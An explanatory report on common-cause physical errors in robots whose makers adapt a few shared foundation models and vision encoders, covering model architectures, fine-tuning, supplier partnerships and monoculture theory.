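# Correlated physical errors when many robot makers build on a few shared foundation models

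## What does it mean for robots to share a model and its errors?

A robot foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that robot makers then adapt to many machines and tasks. Few makers could build one alone. NVIDIA, which publishes the GR00T family of such models, wrote in *GR00T N1* (2025) that the data available for any single humanoid would be orders of magnitude too small. Makers therefore often start from a supplier's model and train it further, so robots with different names, bodies and customers can run on models of common origin. A defect in the original model may then appear in all of them. Reliability engineers call it a common-cause failure when several units fail because of one cause, such as a defect in a part they all contain.

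In a hypothetical case, companies A and B sell competing humanoids built from the same checkpoint, a saved set of the weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model does). A trained its copy for hospital kitchens and B for hotel bars. Each robot reaches for a drinking glass on a patterned tray, and each model estimates that the glass is a few centimetres farther away than it is. A's robot misses the glass, and B's knocks it off the counter. Neither company introduced the error, which came from the shared checkpoint. A's engineers would not have caught it by comparing their robot's estimate with B's, because the two estimates agreed.

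Although the companies are fictional, robots do have trouble with glass. In *StereoPolicy*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot arm to hang up cups. With an ordinary camera, it hung the plastic cup in 12 of 20 attempts, the steel cup in 10 and the glass cup in 1. With a depth camera added, it never hung the glass cup, and the best method they tried hung it 3 times. Depth cameras of this kind measure distance with infrared light. *TransGraspNet* (2026) explains that this light passes through transparent objects, and that their surfaces also produce misleading reflections. In tests for *Masked Depth Modeling for Spatial Perception* (2026), a robot hand using raw depth data could not grasp a transparent storage box, and in *MIR-Depth* (2026), bad depth maps led to planned grasps that hit the table.

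Han and colleagues trained the control part of their system from scratch for each task, and it still had trouble with glass, so robots can share this weakness without sharing a robot model. If two brands of robot both drop glasses, they may be built on the same model, or glass may just be difficult for robots to handle.

### From camera image to motor command

Most of the models at issue are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, write out the structure of OpenVLA, an openly available VLA, as a nest of functions. In words:

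movement = action head( language model( projector( vision encoder( image ) ), instruction ) )

The vision encoder turns the image into numbers, and the projector converts those numbers into a form the language model can process alongside the written instruction. The encoder, projector and language model make up the backbone, the pretrained vision-language model on which developers build a vision-language-action model (VLA). The action head turns the backbone's output into a command. In OpenVLA, the command is typically seven numbers for one arm. Each part gets information about the image only from the part before it. If the encoder produces nearly the same numbers for a tray with a glass and a tray without one, no later part can recover the difference from that image.

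GR00T N1 follows the same plan with a more elaborate action head. Its encoder, SigLIP-2, takes the image at 224 by 224 pixels, and a compression step leaves 64 vectors per frame. A small language model combines these with the instruction. The action head then starts from random noise and refines it in four steps into 16 successive movements. Each step has the form

A ← A + ¼ · V(φ, A, q)

where A is the draft of the movements, q is the robot's reading of its own joints, V is a trained network and φ is the backbone's summary of image and instruction. Because φ stays fixed through all four steps, a glass in the wrong place in φ distorts the whole batch of movements. A last component, specific to the robot's body, converts the result into commands for that body's joints. On a humanoid there is usually one more layer. In its developer guide to the later GR00T 1.7, NVIDIA uses a whole-body controller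 to keep the robot balanced while the arms work. The motors then drive the joints towards their target positions.

The newest models change this design somewhat. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) announced NVIDIA's GR00T 2, a "world action model", on 9 November 2026. It predicts future camera images and movements together, whereas a classic VLA predicts only movements (Yi Yuqin [易玉琴], 2026, *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*). NVIDIA planned to release the weights in December 2026. Makers who adapt them will again start from one checkpoint, so the question of common errors remains.

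Speed is the main difference between a robot's error and a wrong answer in text. A person can read a chatbot's answer before acting on it, though some of that protection is lost when an AI agent runs its own code. GR00T N1 computes its 16 movements in about 64 milliseconds and issues motor actions 120 times a second, and nobody reviews them before the arm moves. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) lists mundane errors: grasps that miss by less than a centimetre, objects released before anything supports them, gradual drift off course, and the wrong object picked up. These matter little when the robot is handling a sponge, but the same miss can injure someone if it involves a knife, a pan of hot oil or a hand in the way, and a better output a moment later does not undo the injury. Some robots run much more slowly. Yi reports that when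 GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, controls a robot in one benchmark, a single round of computation takes 18.56 seconds, which could in principle give a supervisor time to step in.

### What a maker changes and what it leaves alone

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a maker's own robot and tasks. Typically a person steers the robot through the task by remote control a few hundred times, and the training adjusts the model's weights until its movements come close to the recorded ones. The maker chooses which weights to adjust. The default recipe in NVIDIA's *A vision-language-action policy adapted on LIBERO Spatial*, written for GR00T N1.6, updates the action head and the projector. Updating the vision encoder or the language model is optional and takes more memory and computing time. The guide to GR00T 1.7 updates the vision encoder too, freezing only the language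 model. So two makers who both follow NVIDIA's instructions may end up with the same vision encoder or different ones, depending on which instructions they use.

Fine-tuning is small compared with the original training. According to NVIDIA's research page, the company trained N1.6 for 300,000 steps of 16,384 examples each, or about 4.9 billion examples counting repeats. It then fine-tuned the model for its robot experiments with 10,000 to 30,000 steps of about a thousand examples or fewer, at most 0.6% as many. Google DeepMind (2026) says its Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, a VLA that runs on the robot itself, adapts to an entirely new body with a few hours of data.

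An inherited weakness may not survive fine-tuning. The worked example for GR00T 1.7 uses 400 demonstrations of a humanoid moving an apple onto a plate. They contain no drinking glasses, so they don't directly correct an error in how the model locates a glass. Training on them may still change that error, because adjusting weights for one purpose has side effects on others, and these may differ between A and B. Only tests on the fine-tuned models can show how much of the original error remains.

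Makers can also replace the original model. NVIDIA's model page describes moving from N1.6 to N1.7 as a drop-in swap, in which the maker points its software at the new checkpoint and keeps its existing set-up. Such a swap can move many makers within a short time to a new lineage, the chain of checkpoints from which a model descends. They then all receive the new lineage's improvements and any new defects at about the same time.

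### Four degrees of sharing

The strongest form of sharing is identical weights. Robots with different bodies can share weights this way. GR00T N1, for example, controls single arms, pairs of arms and humanoids with one set of weights. Robots with identical weights can still behave differently, because the action head starts from new random noise each time and no two cameras capture quite the same scene.

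Separately fine-tuned descendants come next. The robots of A and B belong here, with one ancestor and two different final stretches of training.

Other robots share only a component, most often the vision encoder. For instance, OpenVLA and the stereo-camera system that Han and colleagues built both use features from the image encoder DINOv2. Models can also represent images similarly without being copies of each other. Lu and colleagues compared the visual features of two VLAs with different training recipes and data, and found that a single linear map from one to the other accounted for about 65% of the variation. However, models with similar features don't necessarily make the same mistakes.

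The weakest form of sharing is common training data, where the models may have no weights in common. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows how data alone can produce a common gap. Suppose a rare kind of case makes up a fraction p of what a model will meet, and several developers train on the same sample of N examples. The sample misses the rare case entirely with probability (1 − p)^N. If one scene in 1,000 has a glass on a patterned tray, a sample of 1,000 scenes has a 37% chance of containing none, and a sample of 3,000 has a 5% chance. When the case is missing, all the models may fail on it together, because nothing in the data sets it apart. Errors that come from randomness in training vary from one run to the next, so separately trained models are less likely to repeat them. The proofs concern yes-or-no classification, which is much simpler than moving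 an arm, but the argument about missing cases does not seem to depend on that. Experiments in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), a study of algorithms that make decisions about people, give some support, since sharing data appeared to make the outcomes of different systems more alike.

### Shared weakness, coincident failure and independence

A shared weakness is a kind of situation in which several robots would all err, whether or not they meet it at the same time. A coincident failure is an event in which several robots or models fail on the same input or in the same short period. If A's robot meets its first patterned tray in March and B's in June, they have a shared weakness but no coincident failure. B might have learned from A's accident if it had heard about it. B would not have that chance if a hotel chain and a hospital group bought the same trays in the same week.

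Robots can share a weakness without sharing a model. In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put mirrors around simulated robot workspaces and tested five control systems, including VLAs, world action models and GPT-6 Astra operating the robot through software tools. The five systems were not all built on the same checkpoint. Without mirrors, they succeeded in 61% to 73% of attempts. With mirrors, all five did worse, and some robots reached for the reflection. Success rates fell by an average of 11 percentage points for Astra and 57 for the worst-affected system. Because a mirror can also obstruct the robot, the researchers repeated the test on two of the systems with plain panels of the same shape. In half or more of the failures specific to mirrors, the robot had touched neither mirror nor panel. The averages do not show how often the systems failed on the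 same arrangement of objects, since two robots that each fail half the time might fail on the same arrangements or on entirely different ones.

Independence is the condition in which one unit's failure says nothing about whether another will fail. Take two robots that each fail once in 100 tries. The chance that both fail on a given try is

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A fails)

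If robots A and B each fail once in 100 tries and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 tries. If they behave identically on identical inputs, B fails whenever A does, so both fail together once in 100 tries. If B fails in a fifth of the cases in which A does, both fail together once in 500 tries.

Over 10,000 tries, the two robots produce about 200 failures between them, whether they are independent or identical. The independent pair has about 198 single failures and one double failure, while the identical pair has 100 double failures and no single ones. Sharing a model therefore makes failures happen together, but does not by itself make them more frequent. This matters most where one robot is supposed to cover for another, or where many accidents at once would do more harm than the same number spread over a year.

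### The idea of monoculture

A shared model may well be better than anything its users could build separately, so sharing could mean fewer failures, though more of them would happen together. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, argued that sharing a more accurate model can even leave its users worse off. They call a population of systems that rely on the same or closely related models a monoculture, by analogy with farming, where a single pathogen can ruin a whole crop of one variety. Computer security had already borrowed the analogy. In their hiring example, two firms each pick one person from the same pool, in random order, using either a private evaluator or a more accurate algorithm open to both. Under certain conditions each firm does best to choose the algorithm, yet both would hire better people on average if both used private evaluators,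 because the second firm gains more from a fresh ranking than from taking the runner-up on the first firm's list. The same year, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, called the spread of a few foundation models through many applications "homogenization". They wrote that any improvement to such a model reaches everything built on it, but so does any flaw, which makes the model a single point of failure.

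Only part of this carries over to robots. The hiring result depends on two firms competing for the same candidates, and robots in separate kitchens do not compete for the same glass. The crop analogy fits much better. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026; Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper), the best-known recent defence of monoculture, concludes that it is less of a problem than critics supposed. This is partly because a fixed number of jobs leaves the same number of people without one however firms choose. That reason does not apply to robot accidents, because their number is not fixed. The paper also argues that faults may be easier to find and remove when outcomes trace back to one algorithm, and this does apply to robots. A supplier that corrects one checkpoint can correct many brands of robot, provided the makers install the correction.

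## Which humanoid makers use whose models?

Among suppliers with publicly known customers, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA work with the most humanoid makers. As of December 2026, three makers work with Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models and seven with NVIDIA's GR00T models. Agile Robots, a Munich company, works with both. Most of this work is still research or early adoption. None of the announcements used for the table below mentions a specific site where a supplied model controls a humanoid doing routine paid work.

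The table lists cases where one company's control model runs, or should soon run, on another company's robots. It includes some non-humanoid warehouse and factory robots because they can inherit errors from the same models.

| Supplier | Model | Robot maker or user | What the supplier provides | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini Robotics 2 | Apptronik (Apollo 2) | VLA for the whole body | Research; demonstrations in July 2026 |
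| Google DeepMind | Gemini Robotics | Boston Dynamics (Atlas) | Models and joint research | Research |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini Robotics | Agile Robots (Agile ONE) | Models, to be improved with data from the robots | Research; phased deployment planned |
| NVIDIA | GR00T N | AGIBOT, Humanoid, LG Electronics, NEURA Robotics, Noble Machines | Weights that the maker can fine-tune | Adoption for industrial use; stage not stated |
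| NVIDIA | GR00T | Agile Robots (Agile ONE SN) | Preinstalled model, onboard computer, software | Research platform, due early 2027 |
| NVIDIA | GR00T | Unitree (H2 Plus) | Model, onboard computer, software | Research platform, due late 2026 |
| NVIDIA | GR00T | Sereact, Bear Robotics | Weights that each company trains further | Warehouse use; stage not stated |
| NVIDIA | GR00T 2 | Foxconn, Nexuni, Siemens | Model, ahead of its public release | Testing and first applications |
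| Skild AI | Skild AI's general robot model | ABB Robotics, Universal Robots, Foxconn | Control model for industrial arms | Partnerships to deploy; stage not stated |
| Physical Intelligence | π0.5 | None confirmed | – | – |

### Google DeepMind and its three partners

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July 2026 as a set of three models, which Parada (2026) describes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. The main model is a VLA that can move a humanoid's whole body, including its feet and fingers. On-Device 2 is a lighter VLA that runs on the robot and needs no internet connection. ER 2 (for "embodied reasoning") plans tasks that take several minutes, passes the steps to the VLA and checks whether they worked. Developers can get ER 2 through Google AI Studio, but only early-access partners can get the VLAs. Robots with unrelated control models could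 therefore share a planner and its errors.

Version 2.5 followed on 10 November. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) calls it Google DeepMind's most capable VLA. According to the product page, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, it works with robots ranging from tabletop machines to full humanoids, including hands with 22 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving). Access is still limited. Companies that want to test the models can join a waitlist, and Google DeepMind describes its work with hardware developers as research partnerships.

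Apptronik, a Texas company, has been a Google DeepMind partner the longest. Demaitre (2024), in *Apptronik partners with Google DeepMind to advance humanoid robots with AI*, reported the start of the partnership in December 2024. Apptronik has also worked with NVIDIA, having announced eight months earlier that it was integrating its system with Project GR00T. In Google DeepMind's July 2026 demonstrations, Apptronik's Apollo 2 walked to a table, picked up a watering can, and put it in a green bin on the bottom shelf. It also tied knots and sealed a ziplock bag.

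Boston Dynamics (2026) announced on 5 January that it would do joint research with Google DeepMind to put Gemini Robotics models on its Atlas humanoid. The companies want to start with industrial tasks in carmaking. The carmaker Hyundai owns a majority of Boston Dynamics.

Agile Robots became a Google DeepMind partner in March. Wessling and Demaitre (2026), in *Agile Robots to deploy Google DeepMind foundation models on its humanoid*, describe a cycle in which the partners deploy robots, collect data from them, train the models on it and deploy again. Agile Robots had by then installed more than 20,000 "robotics solutions", but these predate the partnership, so they are not a count of robots running Gemini. The data cycle matters more for shared errors because, if Google DeepMind trains a general model on data from Agile's factories, whatever the model learns there, correct or not, could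 reach the other partners' robots. Wessling and Demaitre do not report whether the improved models will go to other partners.

### Which of NVIDIA's partners run its model?

A robot maker can use three different things from NVIDIA: the GR00T model, a set of simulators and data-generating tools, and Jetson computers for the robot itself. NVIDIA's partner lists tend to mix them. In its press release of 16 March 2026, NVIDIA (2026) first named ABB Robotics, AGIBOT, Agility, FANUC, Figure and others as companies "building on NVIDIA technology". Further down, it named the five humanoid makers adopting GR00T N models: AGIBOT, Humanoid (a company of that name), LG Electronics, NEURA Robotics and Noble Machines.

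The next table, which sorts humanoid makers, draws on that release, NVIDIA's later announcements, and the January release, in which NVIDIA (2026) listed the humanoid developers that had installed its Jetson Thor computer.

| What the maker takes from NVIDIA | Humanoid makers | Does GR00T control the robot? |
|---|---|---|
| The GR00T model | AGIBOT, Agile Robots (Agile ONE SN), Humanoid, LG Electronics, NEURA Robotics, Noble Machines | Yes, or planned |
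| Simulators or generated data, without being on the March list of GR00T adopters | 1X, Agility, Boston Dynamics, Figure, Hexagon Robotics, Mentee | Not on this evidence |
| Jetson Thor computers, without being on the March list of GR00T adopters | Boston Dynamics, Richtech Robotics, RLWRLD | Not on this evidence |

The lists overstate how many makers use GR00T, though a maker missing from the March list may still use it without announcing it. Figure is the clearest example. NVIDIA counts it among the companies building on its platform, but Figure has its own control model, Helix. Rojas's *NVIDIA expands Isaac robotics platform with new humanoid reference design* (2026) names Helix as a rival to NVIDIA's software. Reports on the November launch of GR00T 2 have the same problem. The Robot Report's *NVIDIA launches GR00T 2 and Isaac Lab 3.0 at CoRL* (2026) lists thirteen companies and universities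 that use "these technologies", without separating users of the model from users of the simulator.

The name GR00T does not show which model a robot runs either, because NVIDIA uses it for a whole family of tools. According to IT Brief Australia, for instance, the manufacturers Foxconn and Foxlink were using GR00T-Mimic in 2025. That tool generates artificial motion data for training, and a company can use it without running a GR00T model on a robot. NVIDIA was similarly vague in its January release, where it said that Franka Robotics, NEURA and Humanoid were using "GR00T-enabled workflows" to simulate, train and validate new behaviours.

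The three products carry different risks. A faulty batch of chips could stop several brands of robot at once, but it would be unlikely to make them all misjudge the distance to the same glass. A shared simulator can affect what separately built models learn, but only the makers in the first row of the table could inherit an error directly from a GR00T checkpoint.

Even for those makers, the public evidence is limited. In its March release, NVIDIA describes them as adopting the models to speed up "industrial deployments of their humanoids", but gives no customer, site or number of robots. A maker could also adopt GR00T for one product or task and use something else for the rest.

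Two humanoids will come with GR00T, and both are meant mainly for researchers. In June, NVIDIA (2026) announced a reference robot that combines Unitree's H2 Plus body, Sharpa's five-fingered hands, a Jetson Thor computer and the GR00T software. It is due to go on sale through Unitree from late 2026, and Ai2, ETH Zurich, Stanford and UC San Diego plan to use it. Agile Robots followed in October with the 1.4-metre, 40-kilogram Agile ONE SN. Yang Liang (2026) reports in *英伟达升级 Isaac 机器人平台* that it comes with GR00T preinstalled and that Agile Robots aims it at universities and research institutes.

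Agile Robots therefore offers or plans robots with models from two rival suppliers. Its Agile ONE and Agile ONE SN might run unrelated models, while the Agile ONE SN and a NEURA humanoid might both run descendants of one model. A customer who wants robots that fail independently therefore cannot choose them by brand alone.

GR00T also runs on robots that are not humanoids. Rojas reports that Sereact uses it to train the software that handles goods on Universal Robots' arms, and that Bear Robotics trains it further for warehouse work and returns. Docca names four early users of GR00T 2. Nexuni is testing it for laundry, Foxconn is applying it to server manufacturing, Siemens is evaluating it, and MicroAGI uses it to swap Ethernet cables with a robot arm.

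NVIDIA released GR00T N1.7 in April 2026 as an early-access model with open weights and a commercial licence, so a maker may download it and use it in products. NVIDIA has promised to release the weights of GR00T 2 in December, but Maldonado (2026), in *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre*, noted in mid-November that the company had not yet announced a licence. On 1 December NVIDIA again described GR00T 2 as an open model. A maker can download an open model without becoming a named partner, so some users may not appear on any list.

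### Skild AI and Physical Intelligence

Skild AI builds a general control model for many kinds of robots. According to NVIDIA's March release, ABB Robotics and Universal Robots are partnering with Skild AI to put its model on industrial and collaborative arms. Foxconn is working with Skild AI on two-armed machines that assemble NVIDIA's Blackwell hardware. These are large companies, so Skild AI could reach many factories quickly, but as far as the release shows, none of the three arrangements involves a humanoid.

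Skild AI is also a customer of NVIDIA, whose tools it uses to generate data and test its model in simulation. Skild's partners use other models too. Sereact runs its GR00T-based software on Universal Robots' arms, and Foxconn is applying GR00T 2.

No humanoid maker can be confirmed as a customer of Physical Intelligence, which develops models including π0.5, but there is some evidence that others build on its work. AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*, a news feed, reported in December 2026 that Multiverse Computing had made two models by shrinking π0.5 by 60%. Both run on a small Jetson computer with 8 gigabytes of memory, which was too little for the original. One scored 30.8% on the MolmoSpaces benchmark, against 20.5% for the original. A robot maker that chose a Multiverse model would be using a version of π0.5 under another name, and might not think of Physical Intelligence as its supplier.

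### Makers that build their own models

Tesla, Figure, 1X and Unitree, some of the best-known humanoid companies, all develop models in-house. If they end up making most of the world's humanoids, a defect in shared models such as Gemini Robotics or GR00T would affect only a minority of machines.

Agility trains its own whole-body control model for Digit, one of the few humanoids with named workplaces. According to NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* (2026), Agility does this training in NVIDIA's simulators and has deployed Digit at the logistics company GXO and the industrial supplier Schaeffler. AIAIAI.FYI also lists an 18-month contract to test Digit in aircraft inspections at a US Air Force base. The control model is only one layer of Digit's software, however, and we cannot tell from its origin which model interprets the camera images.

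A humanoid's maker does not always decide which model the robot runs. Unitree develops models, but it also sells the body of NVIDIA's reference humanoid, and NVIDIA has tested GR00T N1.7 on Unitree's smaller G1, which is popular with researchers. A laboratory that buys a G1 can install GR00T itself.

According to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of a Financial Times report, the Chinese AI labs DeepSeek and Moonshot are moving into models for robots and competing with Google DeepMind to provide the "brain" of humanoids. Their entry could increase or reduce sharing. If makers that now build their own models switched to DeepSeek's, more robots would run on the same weights. If the new labs instead won customers from NVIDIA and Google DeepMind, the same number of robots would be split among more models, and each defect would affect fewer robots.

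Robot makers could also come to rely on general-purpose models. Yi reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on the two-armed tasks of one robot benchmark, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on a different benchmark. Yi sees start-ups that build robot models as facing competition from both these systems and NVIDIA's free models. If that pressure forces some start-ups to give up their own models, fewer independent lineages will remain.

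Rojas goes further and writes that industrial robotics "appears to be converging on fewer, more standardized software foundations". That may prove right, but the article's evidence comes mostly from NVIDIA's own event, where one would expect to find companies that use NVIDIA's products.

### Why some makers buy and others refuse

The main reason to buy a model rather than train one is the cost of data. According to Yi, NVIDIA trained GR00T 2 on about 403,000 hours of first-person human video, 10,000 hours of demonstrations with hand-held grippers, and 23,500 hours of robots under remote control. At 2,000 working hours a year, one person would need about 12 years to record the remote-control data and about 200 to record the video. A large company could pay for that, but a small one would struggle, and computing and researchers would add to the cost. More video does seem to help, and in one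 comparison it raised GR00T 2's average progress on 72 real-robot tasks from 50% to 70%. For GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA found that going from 1,000 to 20,000 hours of human video more than doubled average task completion.

Buying a model is also faster. Docca reports that GR00T 2 succeeded in 71% of attempts across 50 new tasks after one demonstration of each, and in 95% after five. Yi says those five demonstrations amount to less than three minutes of data. A new type of robot still needs some general movement data of its own before it can learn tasks this quickly. Google DeepMind's On-Device 2 typically needs fewer than 200 examples to adapt to a new two-armed robot.

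Expertise in training large models also seems to be scarce, even at companies with plenty of money. Boston Dynamics is backed by a very large carmaker and has decades of experience with robots, but it still partnered with Google DeepMind. Alberto Rodriguez, who leads work on Atlas's behaviour, said the company needed a partner to help it establish new kinds of VLAs for such complex robots.

The companies' reasons for refusing are less well documented, but some are easy to guess. A maker that trains its own model keeps its robots' data, whereas Agile Robots expects operational data to help improve Google DeepMind's models, within agreed rules. A maker may also worry about depending on a supplier that serves its direct competitors or could become a competitor itself. Controlling the model may also be a technical advantage. Yi argues that specialised robot companies can stay ahead of general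 models in precise manipulation, touch and real-time response, and a company that designs both the hand and the model can adjust each to suit the other.

Most of these motives have nothing to do with safety. None of the companies has announced that it chose or avoided a supplier to keep its robots' errors different from those of other brands. Any variety in the market is a by-product of commercial decisions, and later commercial decisions could remove it.

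### The comparison with Android

The Information's *In Robotics, Google Goes Android to Tesla’s Apple* compares Google's plan for robots to its plan for phones. The article, which Li Jia (2026) summarises in *谷歌机器人战略*, is based on an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. He said that Google's strength lies in models rather than robot bodies, and that the company wants other robot companies to use its system. Tesla and Figure, by contrast, each centre their plans on their own flagship humanoid.

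In 2007 and 2008, Google co-founder Sergey Brin gave a similar answer when asked whether Google would build a phone. Google first supplied Android for devices it launched with HTC and T-Mobile, and only later developed its own Pixel phones. Kavukcuoglu has not ruled out a Google humanoid either, so partners have reason to wonder how long Google will remain only a supplier.

The Android analogy fits Google's ambitions better than its current terms. Android spread partly because phone makers could freely take and adapt its code, whereas Google DeepMind still limits its VLAs to selected partners. NVIDIA's downloadable weights are closer to the Android model in that respect. Android also became the system on most of the world's smartphones, while Gemini Robotics has three named humanoid partners, all in research. If Google did match Android's success, a single family of models would control robots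 from many brands, the situation where shared errors would matter most.

### How many humanoids could run a shared model?

The available data do not allow an estimate. To calculate the share of humanoids in use that run a given model, one would add up, over all makers,

(maker's share of humanoids in use) × (fraction of its robots that run the model)

The announcements don't give the number of humanoids each maker has in use or the fraction that run a shared model. They show only which makers probably use one in at least some of their robots. Suppose the named adopters of GR00T had built half of all humanoids in use. The model would control 5% of the world's humanoids if one in ten of their robots ran it, and 50% if all of them did. The announcements are consistent with either figure.

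The number of makers using a model doesn't show how many robots run it. Seven makers work with GR00T, but one large manufacturer with its own model could have more robots than all seven combined. NVIDIA writes in a press release that FANUC, ABB Robotics, YASKAWA and KUKA have more than two million robots installed between them, and that all four are integrating its simulators and Jetson computers into their products. But these are existing industrial robots, and the release does not suggest that GR00T controls them.

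Shipment figures would narrow the range but would not be enough, because a robot's model can change after the sale if the maker updates it or the owner installs another. The name GR00T also covers several models. N1.7 has a newer backbone than N1.6, and GR00T 2 has a different architecture, so two robots that both "run GR00T" may have less in common than the name suggests. For a useful estimate, each maker would need to disclose how many robots it has in service and which checkpoint each robot's model descends from.

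## What do robots inherit from a shared vision encoder?

Robot makers that buy from rival suppliers can still end up with related vision encoders. Most robot models with published designs use an encoder from the SigLIP family, which Google researchers developed. Early studies of similar encoders found blind spots that carried over to other systems. More recent experiments suggest that the encoder often keeps the visual detail that seemed to be missing, and that later parts of the model fail to use it. Robot makers can retrain those later parts, which makes this kind of weakness easier to repair, but makers that don't will still share it.

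### What the training rewards

CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, learns from images and captions collected from the web. One network turns each image into a vector (a list of numbers) and a second network does the same for each caption. Training takes a large batch of image-caption pairs and adjusts both networks so that each image ends up closer to its own caption than to the others. If s_ij is the similarity between image i and caption j, training tries to raise

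exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ)

where τ is a scaling factor and the sum runs over every caption in the batch. The same calculation runs in the other direction, from captions to images.

SigLIP predicts whether each image and caption match separately, without the comparison across the batch. According to *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026), this makes training more stable and easier to scale. SigLIP 2 adds training goals, such as predicting hidden parts of the image, which improve the features for individual regions.

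Training an encoder to match images with captions rewards it for detecting whatever distinguishes one caption from another. Suppose a photo shows a glass near the front edge of a tray, with the caption "a glass on a tray", and the other captions in the batch are about dogs, cars and beaches. An encoder that registers a glass and a tray can already match the photo to its caption. Registering that the glass is four centimetres from the edge would not improve the match, because the caption doesn't mention the distance, though the encoder may keep that detail anyway.

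Meta trained DINOv2 on images without captions. During training, two copies of a network receive versions of the same image that have been cropped and altered differently, and the output of one copy is pushed towards that of the other. The network also learns to predict the features of hidden patches from the rest of the image. This training favours features that capture shapes, textures and layout, but the encoder can ignore whatever the alterations change, such as colour and brightness. It also doesn't teach the encoder to connect images with words, and a robot needs that connection to follow instructions. *MAPS* (2025) describes the two encoders inside one robot model as complementary, with DINOv2 contributing depth and geometry and SigLIP the link to language.

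### Where rival products meet

The table lists the backbone and encoder of the main openly documented robot models. The details for OpenVLA and π0 come from *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), and the details for SmolVLA and π0.5 come from *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale* (2026). The GR00T rows come from NVIDIA's papers, research pages and model cards.

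| Robot model | Developer | Backbone | Vision encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | University researchers and partners | Llama 2 (7B) joined to two encoders | DINOv2 and SigLIP |
| SmolVLA | Hugging Face | SmolVLM2 | SigLIP |
| π0 | Physical Intelligence | PaliGemma | SigLIP |
| π0.5 | Physical Intelligence | PaliGemma | SigLIP |
| GR00T N1 | NVIDIA | Eagle-2 | SigLIP 2 |
| GR00T N1.5 | NVIDIA | Eagle 2.5, tuned further | Not stated |
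| GR00T N1.6 | NVIDIA | Variant of Cosmos-2B | Not stated |
| GR00T N1.7 | NVIDIA | Cosmos-Reason2-2B, from Qwen3-VL | SigLIP 2 |

GR00T N1.7 has the longest known ancestry. Alibaba's Qwen team started the encoder of its vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, from Google's official SigLIP 2 checkpoints, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The model card for NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Reason2* lists Qwen3-VL as its base model, and NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.7 ApplePnP V1* (2026) confirms that N1.7 uses Cosmos-Reason2 with a SigLIP 2 encoder. NVIDIA has validated N1.7 on the Genie 1 robot from the Chinese maker AGIBOT. Chinese developers who build directly on Qwen3-VL inherit the same encoder.

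These encoders share an origin, which is a weaker link than sharing weights. SigLIP and SigLIP 2 are separate checkpoints, and each comes in several sizes. The Qwen team also trained its encoder further, including on roughly two trillion tokens (small units of text and image) together with the rest of the model. The encoder's output in a robot may therefore differ a good deal from that of Google's original. Robots share the most when developers freeze the encoder, leaving its weights unchanged. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.5* (2025) kept the whole backbone frozen in both pretraining and fine-tuning, so any two makers who followed that method had exactly the same encoder.

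Developers have an obvious reason to converge on the same vision encoder, since some perform better than others. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranked combinations with different encoders, and those with SigLIP 2 took the top six places, averaging about 54% to 55% over eleven tests. The best combination with OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 came 25th, at just under 50%.

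However, those tests involve questions about images, and they don't reliably predict how well a model will control a robot. Zhang and colleagues turned nine vision-language models into robot models with the same simple action head. Scores on image questions predicted success well in one simulated environment and hardly at all in two others. In those two, the smallest model, Kosmos-2, roughly matched or beat most of the much larger Qwen models. *Encoder Winners* also found that the best encoder for a small VLA isn't reliably the best for a larger one. So makers who pick SigLIP 2 because it leads the rankings may be giving up variety for a benefit their robots don't get.

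### The bottleneck argument

The case for worrying about a shared encoder starts from a simple fact about functions. Let E be the encoder, H everything after it, c the instruction, and x₁ and x₂ two different scenes. Then

if E(x₁) = E(x₂), then H(E(x₁), c) = H(E(x₂), c)

Apart from random noise in the action head, the robot moves the same way in both scenes, so if they call for different movements, at least one of its movements is wrong. Every robot that uses E unchanged has the same problem with these two scenes. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) applies this reasoning to SmolVLA, which keeps its encoder frozen. The encoder must already capture everything the robot needs, such as each object's precise location, but its training on image questions may not have taught it that.

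The argument strictly holds only when the encoder's two outputs are exactly equal, which rarely happens with real images. If they are close, the later parts of the model can in principle amplify the small difference, but whether they do depends on training. A few hundred demonstrations may not be enough to train them to use so small a difference, especially if changes in lighting affect the encoder's output more than the detail in question does.

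Before anyone tested this on robots, *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) used the same logic to search for errors in systems that generate images, video and 3D scenes from text. If two inputs with different meanings produce the same output, at least one output must be wrong, a principle the paper calls "erroneous agreement." Its tool, MultiMon, searched collections of sentences for pairs that CLIP's text encoder represented as nearly identical but a separate language encoder did not. GPT-4 then looked for patterns in 150 of these pairs and wrote new examples of each. MultiMon found 14 patterns, including confusion over negation, numbers and spatial relations. The researchers gave 100 of the new pairs to four versions of Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and 80% led to at least one wrong image, compared with about 20% of pairs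 from a version of the tool that skipped the search.

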